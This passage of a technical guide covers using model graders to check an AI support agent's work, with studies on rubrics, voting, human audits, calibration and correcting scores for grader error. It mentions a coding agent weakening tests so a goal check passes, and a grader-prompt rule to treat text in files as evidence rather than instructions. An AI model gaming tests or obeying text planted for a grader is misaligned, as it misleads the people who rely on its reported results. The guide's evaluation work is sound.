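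| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA-ordering logs | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

RAND's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point cut in error from the simple method, comes from a comparison with weaker models using the same simple rubric, so it mostly shows the value of a better model. The table is better evidence about the methods. Most of them performed about equally on essays and biology answers, and the elaborate ones did clearly worse on the other two sets. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely. On the DNA logs, four of the five models had the same error (0.188) and otherwise identical statistics with a tuned prompt, which looks more like a broken prompt than real agreement.

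Judging items one at a time helped the three smaller models on biology answers, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. On the DNA logs, it raised the error for all five models. This seems to contradict the RuVerBench result, but the simple method only had to give each log one score from 0 to 6, as RAND's experts had, while the RuVerBench grader had to return a separate verdict on every criterion. A company that wants to know which requirements a reply failed also needs separate verdicts, so for long records I would put more weight on RuVerBench. The models RAND tested are also old by now, and the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

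### Yes or no, or a scale

*RECITE* (2026), which tests whether models can revise eligibility criteria in light of new evidence, offers some support for grading on a scale. It compared a GPT-4o grader with ten experts and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 4 and 0.292 for yes-or-no verdicts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the kappa used for the scale counts a 3 against a 4 as a small disagreement, while a yes against a no is always a complete one.

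In *Autorubric* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch test their open-source grading software on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations and get a different result. The grader matched the reference label 87% of the time on the only yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. On four criteria with scales, such as helpfulness, it matched 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. Facts may be easier to judge than helpfulness, so this doesn't settle the matter either. Rao and Callison-Burch sensibly suggest yes-or-no verdicts where there is a defensible threshold and scales where the differences between steps are meaningful.

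For the clinic company, exposing patient data is a yes-or-no matter. Clarity is a matter of degree, but two yes-or-no criteria already set the cutoff for what is clear enough to send. If the company wants a scale for tracking improvement, each level should describe something observable, such as "the receptionist would need to ask one question".

The grader also needs a verdict for criteria it can't assess. Autorubric allows "cannot assess" and by default drops the criterion from the score, which is dangerous for a gate. If the access log is missing from a case, for example, the grader can't assess whether the agent exposed patient data, and with that criterion dropped, the reply can pass with 100%. The company should treat "cannot assess" on a gate as a failure or send the case to a person, and should keep this verdict separate from "does not apply".

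### One verdict or a majority

Since a grader's verdicts can vary between runs, a company might ask it three times and take the majority. If one call is right with probability $p$, and the calls are independent, a majority of $k$ calls (with $k$ odd) is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Suppose each grader vote is independently correct with probability $p$, and the majority decides. With $p = 0.8$, three votes raise the probability of a correct verdict to 0.896 and five raise it to 0.942. With $p = 0.3$, three votes lower it to 0.216 and five lower it to 0.163. Voting therefore helps on criteria that the grader usually judges correctly and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

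Peng and colleagues found that taking several votes from a grader can help or hurt. On research reports, voting never gained more than 1.2 points. On coding trajectories, the largest gain was 4.5 points, most of it from the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and on these its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five.

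A panel of different models should do better if the models make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined one cheap classifier's most confident errors and found that 96% of the other graders' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Three leading models in RuVerBench shared far fewer of their errors, between 16% and 21%, so a panel may be more useful for agents' work than for short texts. But a panel can do worse than its best member, because two weak graders can outvote a good one. In *Autorubric*, a panel of three models matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time, while its best member alone matched them 60.4% of the time.

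Before adopting voting, the clinic company should grade the same fifty cases twice. If hardly any verdicts change, voting would fix little. The gate may need a different rule, such as failing the reply if any of three verdicts reports exposed data. That rule catches more leaks but also rejects more good replies. If each call wrongly rejects 2% of clean replies, three independent calls together reject nearly 6%.

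### Tools and quoted evidence

The grader in *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, can run code as well as view rendered pages, because an image of a spreadsheet doesn't show whether a total is a formula or a number the agent typed in. It works in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) with no web access, and receives only the agent's files and final response. It doesn't need the task's input files because each criterion includes the expected value. For every criterion, it returns a verdict, a justification and the files it relied on.

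*BankerToolBench* (2026) gives its grader the same software as the agent and a document explaining investment banking conventions. The grader agreed with human bankers on 88.2% of verdicts, while the bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%. The standard deviation across repeated runs was only 0.4%, so voting across them would have added little. These figures are for the whole setup and don't measure how much the tools contributed.

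Tools also let a grader look up outside facts and test whether something works, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such systems. For the late reminders, the grader could send a test reminder. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) grades with ordinary code wherever it can and uses a model only for narrow questions, such as whether a rendered scene matches a reference image closely enough to pass.

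A grader with tools may not use them. In *Outcomes*, a worked example for developers, Anthropic employees Nowicki and Bhat (2026) warn that by default a grader tends to approve everything. If the rubric asks it to check that a report covers a topic, it can skim for a paragraph on the topic and pass the report. They advise asking for something specific, such as the section's dollar figure, so that the grader has to find it.

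Quotations make such demands enforceable. In *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates how mature AI agents are by inspecting their code, graders return quotes with each rating and a program checks them against the files. Under their prompt, the graders must also abstain when the evidence might be in a file they haven't seen, and treat text in the files as evidence, not as instructions. The second rule matters for support work too, because a clinic's message or the agent's reply could contain a sentence addressed to the grader. A program can confirm that a quotation exists, but somebody still has to judge whether it supports the verdict. The model's explanation also may not show how it reached its verdict, since models can rationalize afterwards.

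### Reasonable defaults

Autorubric's defaults are a sensible starting point. It uses one grader, makes a separate call for each criterion and requires a short explanation that cites the work. If there are several graders, it takes the majority on yes-or-no criteria and the mean on scales. It shuffles the options in multiple-choice questions because some models tend to pick options in certain positions. If the company supplies labeled work, each prompt includes three examples per criterion, balanced between verdicts so that they don't bias the grader toward one.

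Rao and Callison-Burch tested these settings on 80 of their conversations. The defaults (with examples) raised exact agreement over a bare setup by 3.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of model made a much larger difference, since the three scored 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4% with the same settings. They ran each setup only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

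Prompt wording doesn't transfer well between models either. When Peng and colleagues told graders to count a criterion as met only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding trajectories, while Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. The clinic company should choose a capable model first, then test any change in settings on its own cases.

### A grading loop from start to finish

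Once the grader works, its verdicts can go back to the agent. Outcomes, the grading feature in Claude Managed Agents, automates this. A company using it writes a description of the deliverable for the agent and a rubric for the grader. The rubric is a text file that the company can upload once and reuse. When the agent finishes a draft, the system starts a grader with its own context window, so the grader can't see the agent's conversation or reasoning. Anthropic says this is meant to keep the agent's choices from influencing the grader.

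However, Nowicki and Bhat state that each fresh grader has "the same model and tools as the writer", so the grader is independent of the agent only in what it has read.

Each round ends with one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The work meets the rubric | The session stops |
| Needs revision | The work misses at least one criterion | The agent gets the feedback and tries again |
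| Maximum iterations reached | The work still falls short at the cap | The session stops after a last message, with no more grading |
| Failed | The rubric doesn't fit the deliverable | The session stops |
| Interrupted | The user stopped the work | The user can set a new outcome |

The cap is three iterations by default, and the company can set it anywhere up to 20. If every run reaches the cap with the same complaint, Nowicki and Bhat advise against simply raising it, because the agent evidently can't act on the feedback. More rounds also give the grader more chances to pass bad work by mistake.

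In their example, the agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars, and the rubric listed seven topics and a check of every citation. The first draft covered five topics adequately. It gave no figure for demand charges (fees based on peak power use), and it cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. The rubric required the company's official annual or quarterly report. The agent added the figure and cited a document from the regulator's website instead of the article, but the grader rejected that source too because it was a press release filed with the regulator. On the third pass, the agent cited the financial statements and the grader accepted the brief. The run took about 13 minutes.

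The grader may have accepted a brief based on an outdated report, though. The rubric required EVgo's most recent report, and the brief cited the loss for 2024. EVgo's report for 2025 should have been out by the time of the run in May 2026, but none of the grader's explanations mentions whether the report was the latest. The criterion combined several requirements (an official loss figure, the right kind of document and the latest one), and the grader seems to have checked all but the last. The grader also wrote its feedback in paragraphs, although the rubric required a line of totals followed by bullet points, so a company shouldn't rely on a program to read the feedback.

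Anthropic reports that Outcomes raised agents' success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In its internal tests, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say who judged success. If the judge was the same kind of grader that Outcomes uses, some of the gain could come from agents learning what that grader accepts.

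### Graders that read only the conversation

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a lighter version of the loop called /goal. The user types a condition, such as "All tests in test/auth pass", and after every turn a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation. It returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason. Anthropic says this model calls no tools, so it can judge only what Claude has already shown in the conversation. If Claude runs the tests, the model can read the output, but it can't check for itself whether Claude also weakened a test. The manual therefore suggests adding conditions such as "no other test file is modified".

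OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a /goal command of its own that is stricter about proof. Its grader also works from the transcript, but according to OpenHands it looks there for authoritative evidence, such as file contents or test results, and doesn't accept the agent's word that the work is complete. The grader lists any missing proof, and the agent gets this list as its next instruction. If the software can't parse the verdict, it counts the goal as unfinished. OpenHands advises using a separate instance for the grader "even if you reuse the same model", to track costs and avoid shared settings. A separate instance of the same model is much less independent than a different model.

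LangChain's manual *Grading rubrics* describes a similar feature in a toolkit for building agents. The developer can choose any model as the grader and decide whether to give it tools. Without tools, this grader too reasons from the transcript alone. The feature returns a separate result when the grader crashes, which keeps a company from counting a network fault as bad work.

For the clinic company, a grader that sees only the conversation is enough to stop the agent from quitting early. To check a reply before it goes out, the company needs a grader that can also inspect the account. That grader should be able to read settings and send test reminders but not change anything, since it would otherwise be a second agent working unsupervised on live clinics. The loop should also handle the gate differently from the other criteria. The agent can rewrite a confusing reply or remove a patient's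 name from a draft, but it can't undo opening a patient's record. If the grader finds in the access log that the agent opened one, the case should go to a person instead of back to the agent.

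## Checking the grader against people's judgments

The clinic company's grader can now score every reply, but nobody knows how often it is right. To find out, people have to judge some of the same replies by the same criteria, without seeing the grader's verdicts.

### Drawing and labeling an audit sample

An audit sample is a set of current work that people label to measure the grader's errors. The simplest way to get one is to pick cases at random from the last few weeks. Cases from last year, or cases that customers complained about, would measure the grader on a different mix of work. The company should also leave out cases it used while writing the grader's prompt, because the grader will probably do better on those than on new ones.

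If failures are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them. Suppose that last month the grader accepted 1,800 replies on one criterion and rejected 200 (these figures are invented, like all the company's figures). The company labels 100 accepted replies and 100 rejected ones, and people find that 6 of the accepted replies and 80 of the rejected ones fail the criterion. Each accepted reply in the sample represents 18 replies and each rejected one represents 2, so over the whole month the grader passed about 108 failures and caught about 160. Its false acceptance rate was therefore about 40%. Using the sample counts without weighting them would give 6 of 86, or 7%. The 40% estimate is rough, since it depends heavily on six replies.

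Leaks of patient data should be so rare that even a large sample may contain none. The company can plant some by adding a patient's name to good replies or a needless record lookup to an access log, much as Mohammadi planted faults in a simulated support desk. Even a grader that catches 20 out of 20 planted leaks could be missing as many as 14% of leaks like them. Real leaks may also be harder to spot than the ones staff invent.

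Two people should label each case without seeing each other's answers or the grader's. Someone who reads the grader's explanation first may find it plausible and stop checking the case. Peng and colleagues had a hired team and an internal group label all 2,458 cases in RuVerBench this way. They chose the hired teams by testing several candidates on a trial set and keeping the most accurate.

Their written instructions would mostly suit a support desk too. Annotators judged what the agent did and ignored what it said it would do, so a plan to run a test didn't count as running one. They flagged unclear items instead of guessing. They marked a criterion as met only if they had positive evidence, not just because they saw no obvious violation. That rule doesn't work for a prohibition such as the clinic company's gate, because the only possible evidence of compliance is a reply and an access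 log that show no violation.

The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by going back to the work. For *Trace2Eval*, a test of coding agents built from real users' requests, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) had a third annotator read both sets of scores and reasons, examine the work and decide. Other projects average the scores, which suits a ten-point scale but not a yes-or-no criterion. Whichever method the company uses, it should keep the original labels. If its staff often disagree about a criterion, the wording probably needs work, and it's too early to conclude that the grader is at fault.

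All this labeling took Peng and colleagues about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case. At that rate, 200 cases would take the clinic company 40 hours. The company would probably need less time, because support cases are much shorter than most of the work in RuVerBench.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa

Suppose two employees label 200 randomly chosen replies on the criterion about unexplained technical terms and settle their disagreements. The table compares their labels with the grader's verdicts.

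| | Grader: met | Grader: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: met | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| People: unmet | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Accuracy is the share of the grader's verdicts that match people's, here (144 + 35)/200, or 89.5%. A grader that accepted every reply would score 75%, so 89.5% is less impressive than it sounds.

Balanced accuracy averages the grader's accuracy on met and on unmet cases:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{144}{150} + \frac{35}{50}\right) = \frac{0.96 + 0.70}{2} = 0.83$$

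A grader that accepted everything would score only 50% by this measure.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.895, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the grader handed out its verdicts at random, in the same proportions. The grader accepts 79.5% of the replies and people accept 75%, so

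$$p_e = 0.795 \times 0.75 + 0.205 \times 0.25 = 0.6475$$

and kappa is 0.70.

The grader passed 15 of the 50 bad replies, a false acceptance rate of 30%, even though all three figures look respectable. Its false rejection rate is 4%. With only 50 bad replies in the sample, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 19% to 44%. To narrow it to between 24% and 37%, the company would need 200 bad replies, which means labeling about 800 replies in all.

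The false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted replies that are bad, which is 15 of 159, or 9%. That share depends on the agent as well as the grader. If the agent improves until only 50 replies in 1,000 fail, and the grader's error rates stay the same, only 1.6% of accepted replies are bad. Accuracy rises to 94.7% and kappa falls to 0.54, although the grader hasn't changed. Balanced accuracy stays at 83%. The company therefore shouldn't use accuracy or kappa to compare graders on criteria that fail at different rates.

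An organization should record, separately for each criterion, how often the grader passes work that people fail and how often it fails work that people pass. It can then use these error rates to correct the grader's average scores when comparing versions of the agent.

### How well graders do on agents' work

RuVerBench is probably the best evidence on how accurately models judge individual criteria in long work. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding trajectories. The scores below are balanced accuracies, averaged over four kinds of criteria.

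| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of both human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, the best models did about as well as the people. On coding, GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group but clearly worse than the hired one. The comparison slightly favors the people, because any label both groups agreed on became the right answer, so neither group could be marked wrong.

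The coding results show why balanced accuracy matters. Agents had met 698 of the 843 coding criteria, so a model that marked every criterion as met would have been 83% accurate.

Some kinds of criteria were harder for the graders than others. On research reports, the median model scored about 94 on format but only 87 on reasoning and 89 on facts. On coding, the median was about 76 for criteria on tool use and on system and project rules, and about 81 for planning and for the requested outcome. But individual models differed a lot. Among coding criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on tool use, at 90.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst on it, at 72.1. GPT-5.4 was weakest on whether the agent had done the task at all (86.4). These figures are noisy, since only about 92 criteria concerned tool use, and agents had probably failed about 16 of those. Still, the clinic company's gate, whether the support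 agent opened patient records it didn't need, involves both tool use and rules, so the company should check it separately from everything else.

The models' two main kinds of mistakes were accepting partial evidence as complete and adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one example, a user asked a coding agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent refused, but it quoted a hidden instruction to explain why. The criterion was about keeping the hidden instructions hidden, but the grader passed the agent for protecting the key, which the criterion didn't cover.

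Some models also tended to be strict or lenient, and this could change with the kind of work. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient, and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. The ranking of the graders also shifted somewhat depending on which model had produced the coding trajectory, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The company should test its grader on work from its own agent, because a benchmark can only suggest which models to try.

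A company's own figures may well be lower than those in the table, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria before they started, and a company's rubric will usually still contain some. But newer models have come out since the test, and they may be better graders.

### Partly met criteria and criteria about values

If graders tend to accept partial evidence as complete, a company might add a middle level to the scale. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for criteria about values. Each of its 4,335 tasks puts two values in conflict without saying so in the instructions, and a grader reads the trajectory to see how far the agent acted on each. Line 4 of the clinic company's goals document, "Put existing customers before new ones", is a priority of this kind.

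Each item in these rubrics describes one behavior for each score of 2, 1 or 0, and psychologists proofread the descriptions. For line 4, the agent might earn 2 points for taking up the existing customer's case first, 1 for starting with the new customer but handing the existing customer's case to a colleague, and 0 for leaving the existing customer to wait.

But a middle level creates a new way to be too generous. With $y_i$ as the points for item $i$ and $w_i$ as its weight, the score for one value, scaled to run from 0 to 10, is

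$$A = 10 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

If an agent deserves 0 on every item but the grader gives it 1 each time for good intentions, it scores 5 out of 10. A grader that overuses the middle score would also make different agents look alike. Dong and colleagues' 14 models all had average scores between 5.94 and 6.27 on a set of five moral values such as care and loyalty. They conclude that the models share similar values, which may be right, but a grader that overused the middle score could produce the same pattern. Before relying on such a scale, a company should compare the grader's 0s, 1s and 2s with people's in a table. Many cases where people gave 0 and the grader gave 1 would reveal the problem.

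Shi and colleagues also scored work from 0 to 2 on 11 dimensions of quality, and they aligned their grader with human judgments in two stages. First, they revised the descriptions of each score until human annotators agreed well with one another, then fixed the human scores as the reference. Second, they gave the grader the same rubric. Its scores didn't match the reference closely enough, so they revised its instructions over several rounds, adding what evidence it needed and where the boundaries between scores lay. They didn't change the dimensions, the weights or the human scores.

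This order is sensible because a company that revises the human labels and the grader's instructions at the same time can move the standard toward whatever the grader already does. But a grader can also fit one set of labels too closely, so the clinic company should use some of its labeled cases to revise the instructions and others to measure the errors.

After these revisions, the grader agreed with the human reference on whether work was usable 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for people. Any score above 0 counted as usable, so if people gave a web page 1 and the grader gave it 2, they still agreed. The figure therefore doesn't measure whether the grader overrates partly finished work. Shi and colleagues report that the grader's exact agreement was as good as people's on some dimensions, including software architecture, and acknowledge room for improvement.

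### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers call a grader calibrated when its scores match the human scale, so that a 4 from the grader means the same as a 4 from a person. They also use the word when a grader's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A grader can be calibrated in one sense but not the other.

Correlation is a poor test of whether a grader's scores match the human scale. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had agents solve consulting cases in simulated interviews, and a grader scored the transcripts from 0 to 10. In a check on 20 cases, the grader's scores correlated at 0.71 with people's, but people gave lower scores. In another check, on 500 transcripts with three human raters each, the correlation was 0.887.

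| Dimension | Correlation with people | Within one point of people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.873 | 90.4% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.840 | 67.4% |
| Business sense | 0.864 | 84.4% |
| Communication | 0.899 | 72.0% |
| Overall | 0.887 | 85.0% |

Communication had the highest correlation of the four dimensions but the second-lowest share of scores within a point. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and a constant gap between them doesn't affect it. A grader that gave every transcript two points too many would have a correlation of 1.

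A one-point margin is also generous, because the average scores of nine agent designs using the same underlying model ranged only from 6.38 to 8.28. An error of one point could change an agent's ranking considerably. The human raters were also least consistent with one another on quantitative reasoning, which may partly explain the grader's errors. Yang and colleagues suggest stricter calibration for quantitative reasoning and communication.

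A company can correct a constant gap by rescaling. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, do this as the last step of a method called RULERS. A model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, which it uses unchanged for every piece of work. The grader scores each item from 0 to 2 and cites evidence from the text. Then a regression, fitted to 200 examples that people have scored, combines the results into one number, $z$. The final score is

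$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}(F_Z(z))$$

rounded to the nearest score on the scale. $F_Z(z)$ is the share of the 200 examples whose combined number is no higher than $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ finds the human score at the same position. If a text ranks above 80% of the examples, it gets the score that stands at the 80% point among the human scores.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. On student essays scored by GPT-4o mini, asking the model directly for a single score gave a kappa of 0.458. Rescaling those scores with the same 200 examples raised it to 0.541, and the full RULERS method reached 0.708. Without the final matching of positions, RULERS scored 0.657. Rescaling helps, but most of the gain seems to come from giving the regression several informative checklist results instead of one overall score.

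RULERS's advantage was much less clear on summaries. With 100 labeled examples, it scored 0.339, compared with 0.374 for rescaled direct scores. With 200 examples, it scored 0.398, compared with 0.366. The standard errors were about 0.03, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better. All four models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may need less correction.

Rescaling also has limits, some of which more data won't remove. If the grader gives long replies higher scores and people don't, stretching or shifting the scores still leaves the long replies ranked highest. Rescaling also doesn't work on a plain yes-or-no verdict, because there is no scale to adjust. And if the agent changes and makes new kinds of mistakes, the adjusted scores may no longer match people's judgments, so the company would have to label new examples.

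For yes-or-no criteria, stated confidence is more useful. Suppose the clinic company's grader gives a confidence level with each of the 200 verdicts in the audit sample. It gives 98% for 150 verdicts, of which 141 (94%) are right, and 80% for the other 50, of which 38 (76%) are right. The grader is slightly overconfident in both groups, but its less confident verdicts are wrong more often, so the company can use the confidence levels to choose which verdicts a person reviews. Reviewing the 50 less confident verdicts, a quarter of the sample, would catch 12 of the grader's 21 errors.

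Confidence scores can be well calibrated without being useful. If the grader gave every verdict a confidence of 90%, the scores would nearly match its 89.5% accuracy but wouldn't help the company choose which replies to review. The company should also look at the nine errors the grader made with high confidence. If most are false acceptances, bad replies will still get through however carefully people review those with low-confidence verdicts.

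### When graders agree with one another

Checking whether several graders agree is faster than having people label replies, but graders can agree and still be wrong. For example, a second copy of the clinic company's grader would agree with the first on most replies and pass most of the same 15 bad ones.

Different models can also return the same wrong verdict. In a trial before their main experiment, Han and Kim used a criterion requiring that a response not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude correctly explained that the response failed the criterion but still returned "true". The negative wording seems to have caused Claude's error. The clinic company has two negatively worded criteria, "no unexplained technical terms" and "no patient data", so its staff should check that the grader's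 explanations match its verdicts.

In the main experiment, from October 2026, a model clarified disputed criteria without seeing any human labels, and the graders then agreed more with one another but did not agree more with experts. As a control, Han and Kim had the same model edit an equal number of other criteria. The table shows the results for news summaries, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, for agreement among the graders and Kendall's tau for agreement with experts.

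| Rubric | Agreement among graders | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria edited | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The control shows that editing alone doesn't explain the rise in agreement among the graders. The 95% interval for the change in agreement with the experts is -0.037 to 0.021, so the edits may have slightly lowered or raised it, but a large improvement is unlikely. Editing the other criteria gave slightly better agreement with the experts than clarifying the disputed ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

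Han and Kim's explanation is that the model couldn't know which reading of a criterion the experts had in mind. Suppose the clinic company's graders disagree about whether "time zone" is a technical term. If a model added to the criterion that it is, the graders would agree perfectly, but they would be wrong to fail replies that mention time zones without an explanation, because receptionists know what a time zone is.

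A company could drop disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric*, a 2026 method by Mengting Chen and colleagues, uses agreement among graders to estimate how measurable each criterion is and removes the least measurable ones. According to Han and Kim, this raised agreement with human labels on the JudgmentBench test. The two results don't really conflict, because removing an unclear criterion gets rid of noise, whereas rewriting it commits every grader to one reading, which may be wrong.

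But dropping criteria is riskier for a company than for a benchmark. A benchmark can replace a bad criterion with another, while the clinic company wrote its criteria to cover particular lines of its goals document. If it drops the one about technical terms, its graders may agree better on the rest, but only one criterion will cover line 3. People should decide whether to drop a criterion. In *SWE Atlas*, a test of coding agents (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed every task, and a criterion was dropped if at least two of them called it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

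Disagreement among graders is still a good way to choose which replies people should check. The clinic company could spend most of its labeling time on replies its graders disagree about, as long as it also labels a random sample of the replies they agree on. Otherwise it would miss the failures that all of its graders pass.

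## Correcting for the grader's errors when agent versions are compared

The clinic company will most want to correct its grader's scores when it is deciding whether to release a new version of the support agent. The correction is simple algebra using the error rates from an audit sample. But it works for comparing versions only if the grader errs equally often on both versions' work, and recent studies show that graders often don't.

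### From the judged rate to the true rate

Let $p$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of cases that people would pass if they applied the rubric to all of them. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of successes that the grader accepts. Let FPR (the false positive rate, another name for the false acceptance rate) be the share of failures that it accepts. The judged rate $q$, the share of all cases that the grader accepts, is then

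$$q = \text{TPR}\,p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

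Suppose the clinic company's grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 for whole replies. If it accepts 62% of replies, the true success rate is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. The raw score is 2 points too high in this case, but subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct every score, because the error depends on how good the work is. If 20% of replies were good, the grader would accept 34%, and if 90% were good, it would accept 83%.

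The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts good and bad work equally often. If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by this index. With an index of 0.70, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7, which understates the improvement but has the right sign.

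With the same error rates, an acceptance is also less reliable on harder work. Out of 100 cases at a success rate of 60%, the grader accepts 54 good replies and 8 bad ones, so 87% of the accepted replies are good. If the company gives the agent harder cases, such as moving a clinic's whole calendar from another product, and only 20% succeed, the grader accepts 18 good replies and 16 bad ones, so only 53% of the accepted replies are good.

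### How precise the correction is

A corrected rate has two sources of uncertainty, the sample of graded cases and the sample of labeled ones. Lee and colleagues combine them in an approximate variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of graded cases, $m_0$ the number of labeled failures and $m_1$ the number of labeled successes. If the company grades 1,000 cases and labels 200, of which 80 failed and 120 succeeded, the corrected rate is 60% give or take 8 points. If it ignored the grader and counted successes among the 200 labeled cases, it would get 60% give or take 7 points.

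A corrected estimate can be less precise than one made directly from the labels used for the correction. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same number of labels directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

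With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often models recommend items that a catalog doesn't contain. For a film catalog, people had labeled only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction also can't recover faults that a grader never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch from a live transaction service in which the grader reported no defects but people confirmed 23.

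The correction would save a lot of labeling if the company could measure the error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even when the success rate changes, as long as TPR and FPR stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption when it applies error rates from 164 labeled pairs of review comments to a set of 65,704 pairs. That may be reasonable within a single set, but it is harder to justify for a new version of an agent, which may fail in new ways.

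### Reusing the old version's error rates

Suppose the old agent usually fails by leaving the wrong time zone in place. The new one often fails by correcting the time zone of the wrong branch, then writing a clear reply with a list of steps. That failure is harder to spot. Both versions succeed 60% of the time, but the grader's false positive rate is 0.20 on the old version's work and 0.35 on the new version's.

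| | Old version | New version | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.35 | |
| Judged rate | 62% | 68% | 6 points |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 60% | 68.6% | 8.6 points |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The raw scores show a false gain of 6 points, and correcting them with the old error rates makes it bigger. To see why, let $\delta$ be the part of the judged difference that comes from the change in error rates:

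$$\delta = (\text{TPR}_{new}-\text{TPR}_{old})\,p_{new} + (\text{FPR}_{new}-\text{FPR}_{old})(1-p_{new})$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 points. If $J$ is Youden's index for the old version and $D$ is the true difference, the judged difference is $JD + \delta$. The reused correction divides this by $J$ and returns $D + \delta/J$. This restores the true difference but magnifies the false one from 6 points to 6/0.70, or 8.6.

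When two versions are close, $D$ is small and $\delta$ can easily outweigh it. If the new version's true success rate were only 55%, the grader would still accept about 65% of its replies. The company would measure a 3-point gain even though the true success rate had fallen by 5 points, and reusing the correction would raise the false gain to nearly 5 points.

This can happen with real graders. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw grades. Correcting both models' grades with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Youden's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers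 from its wrong ones.

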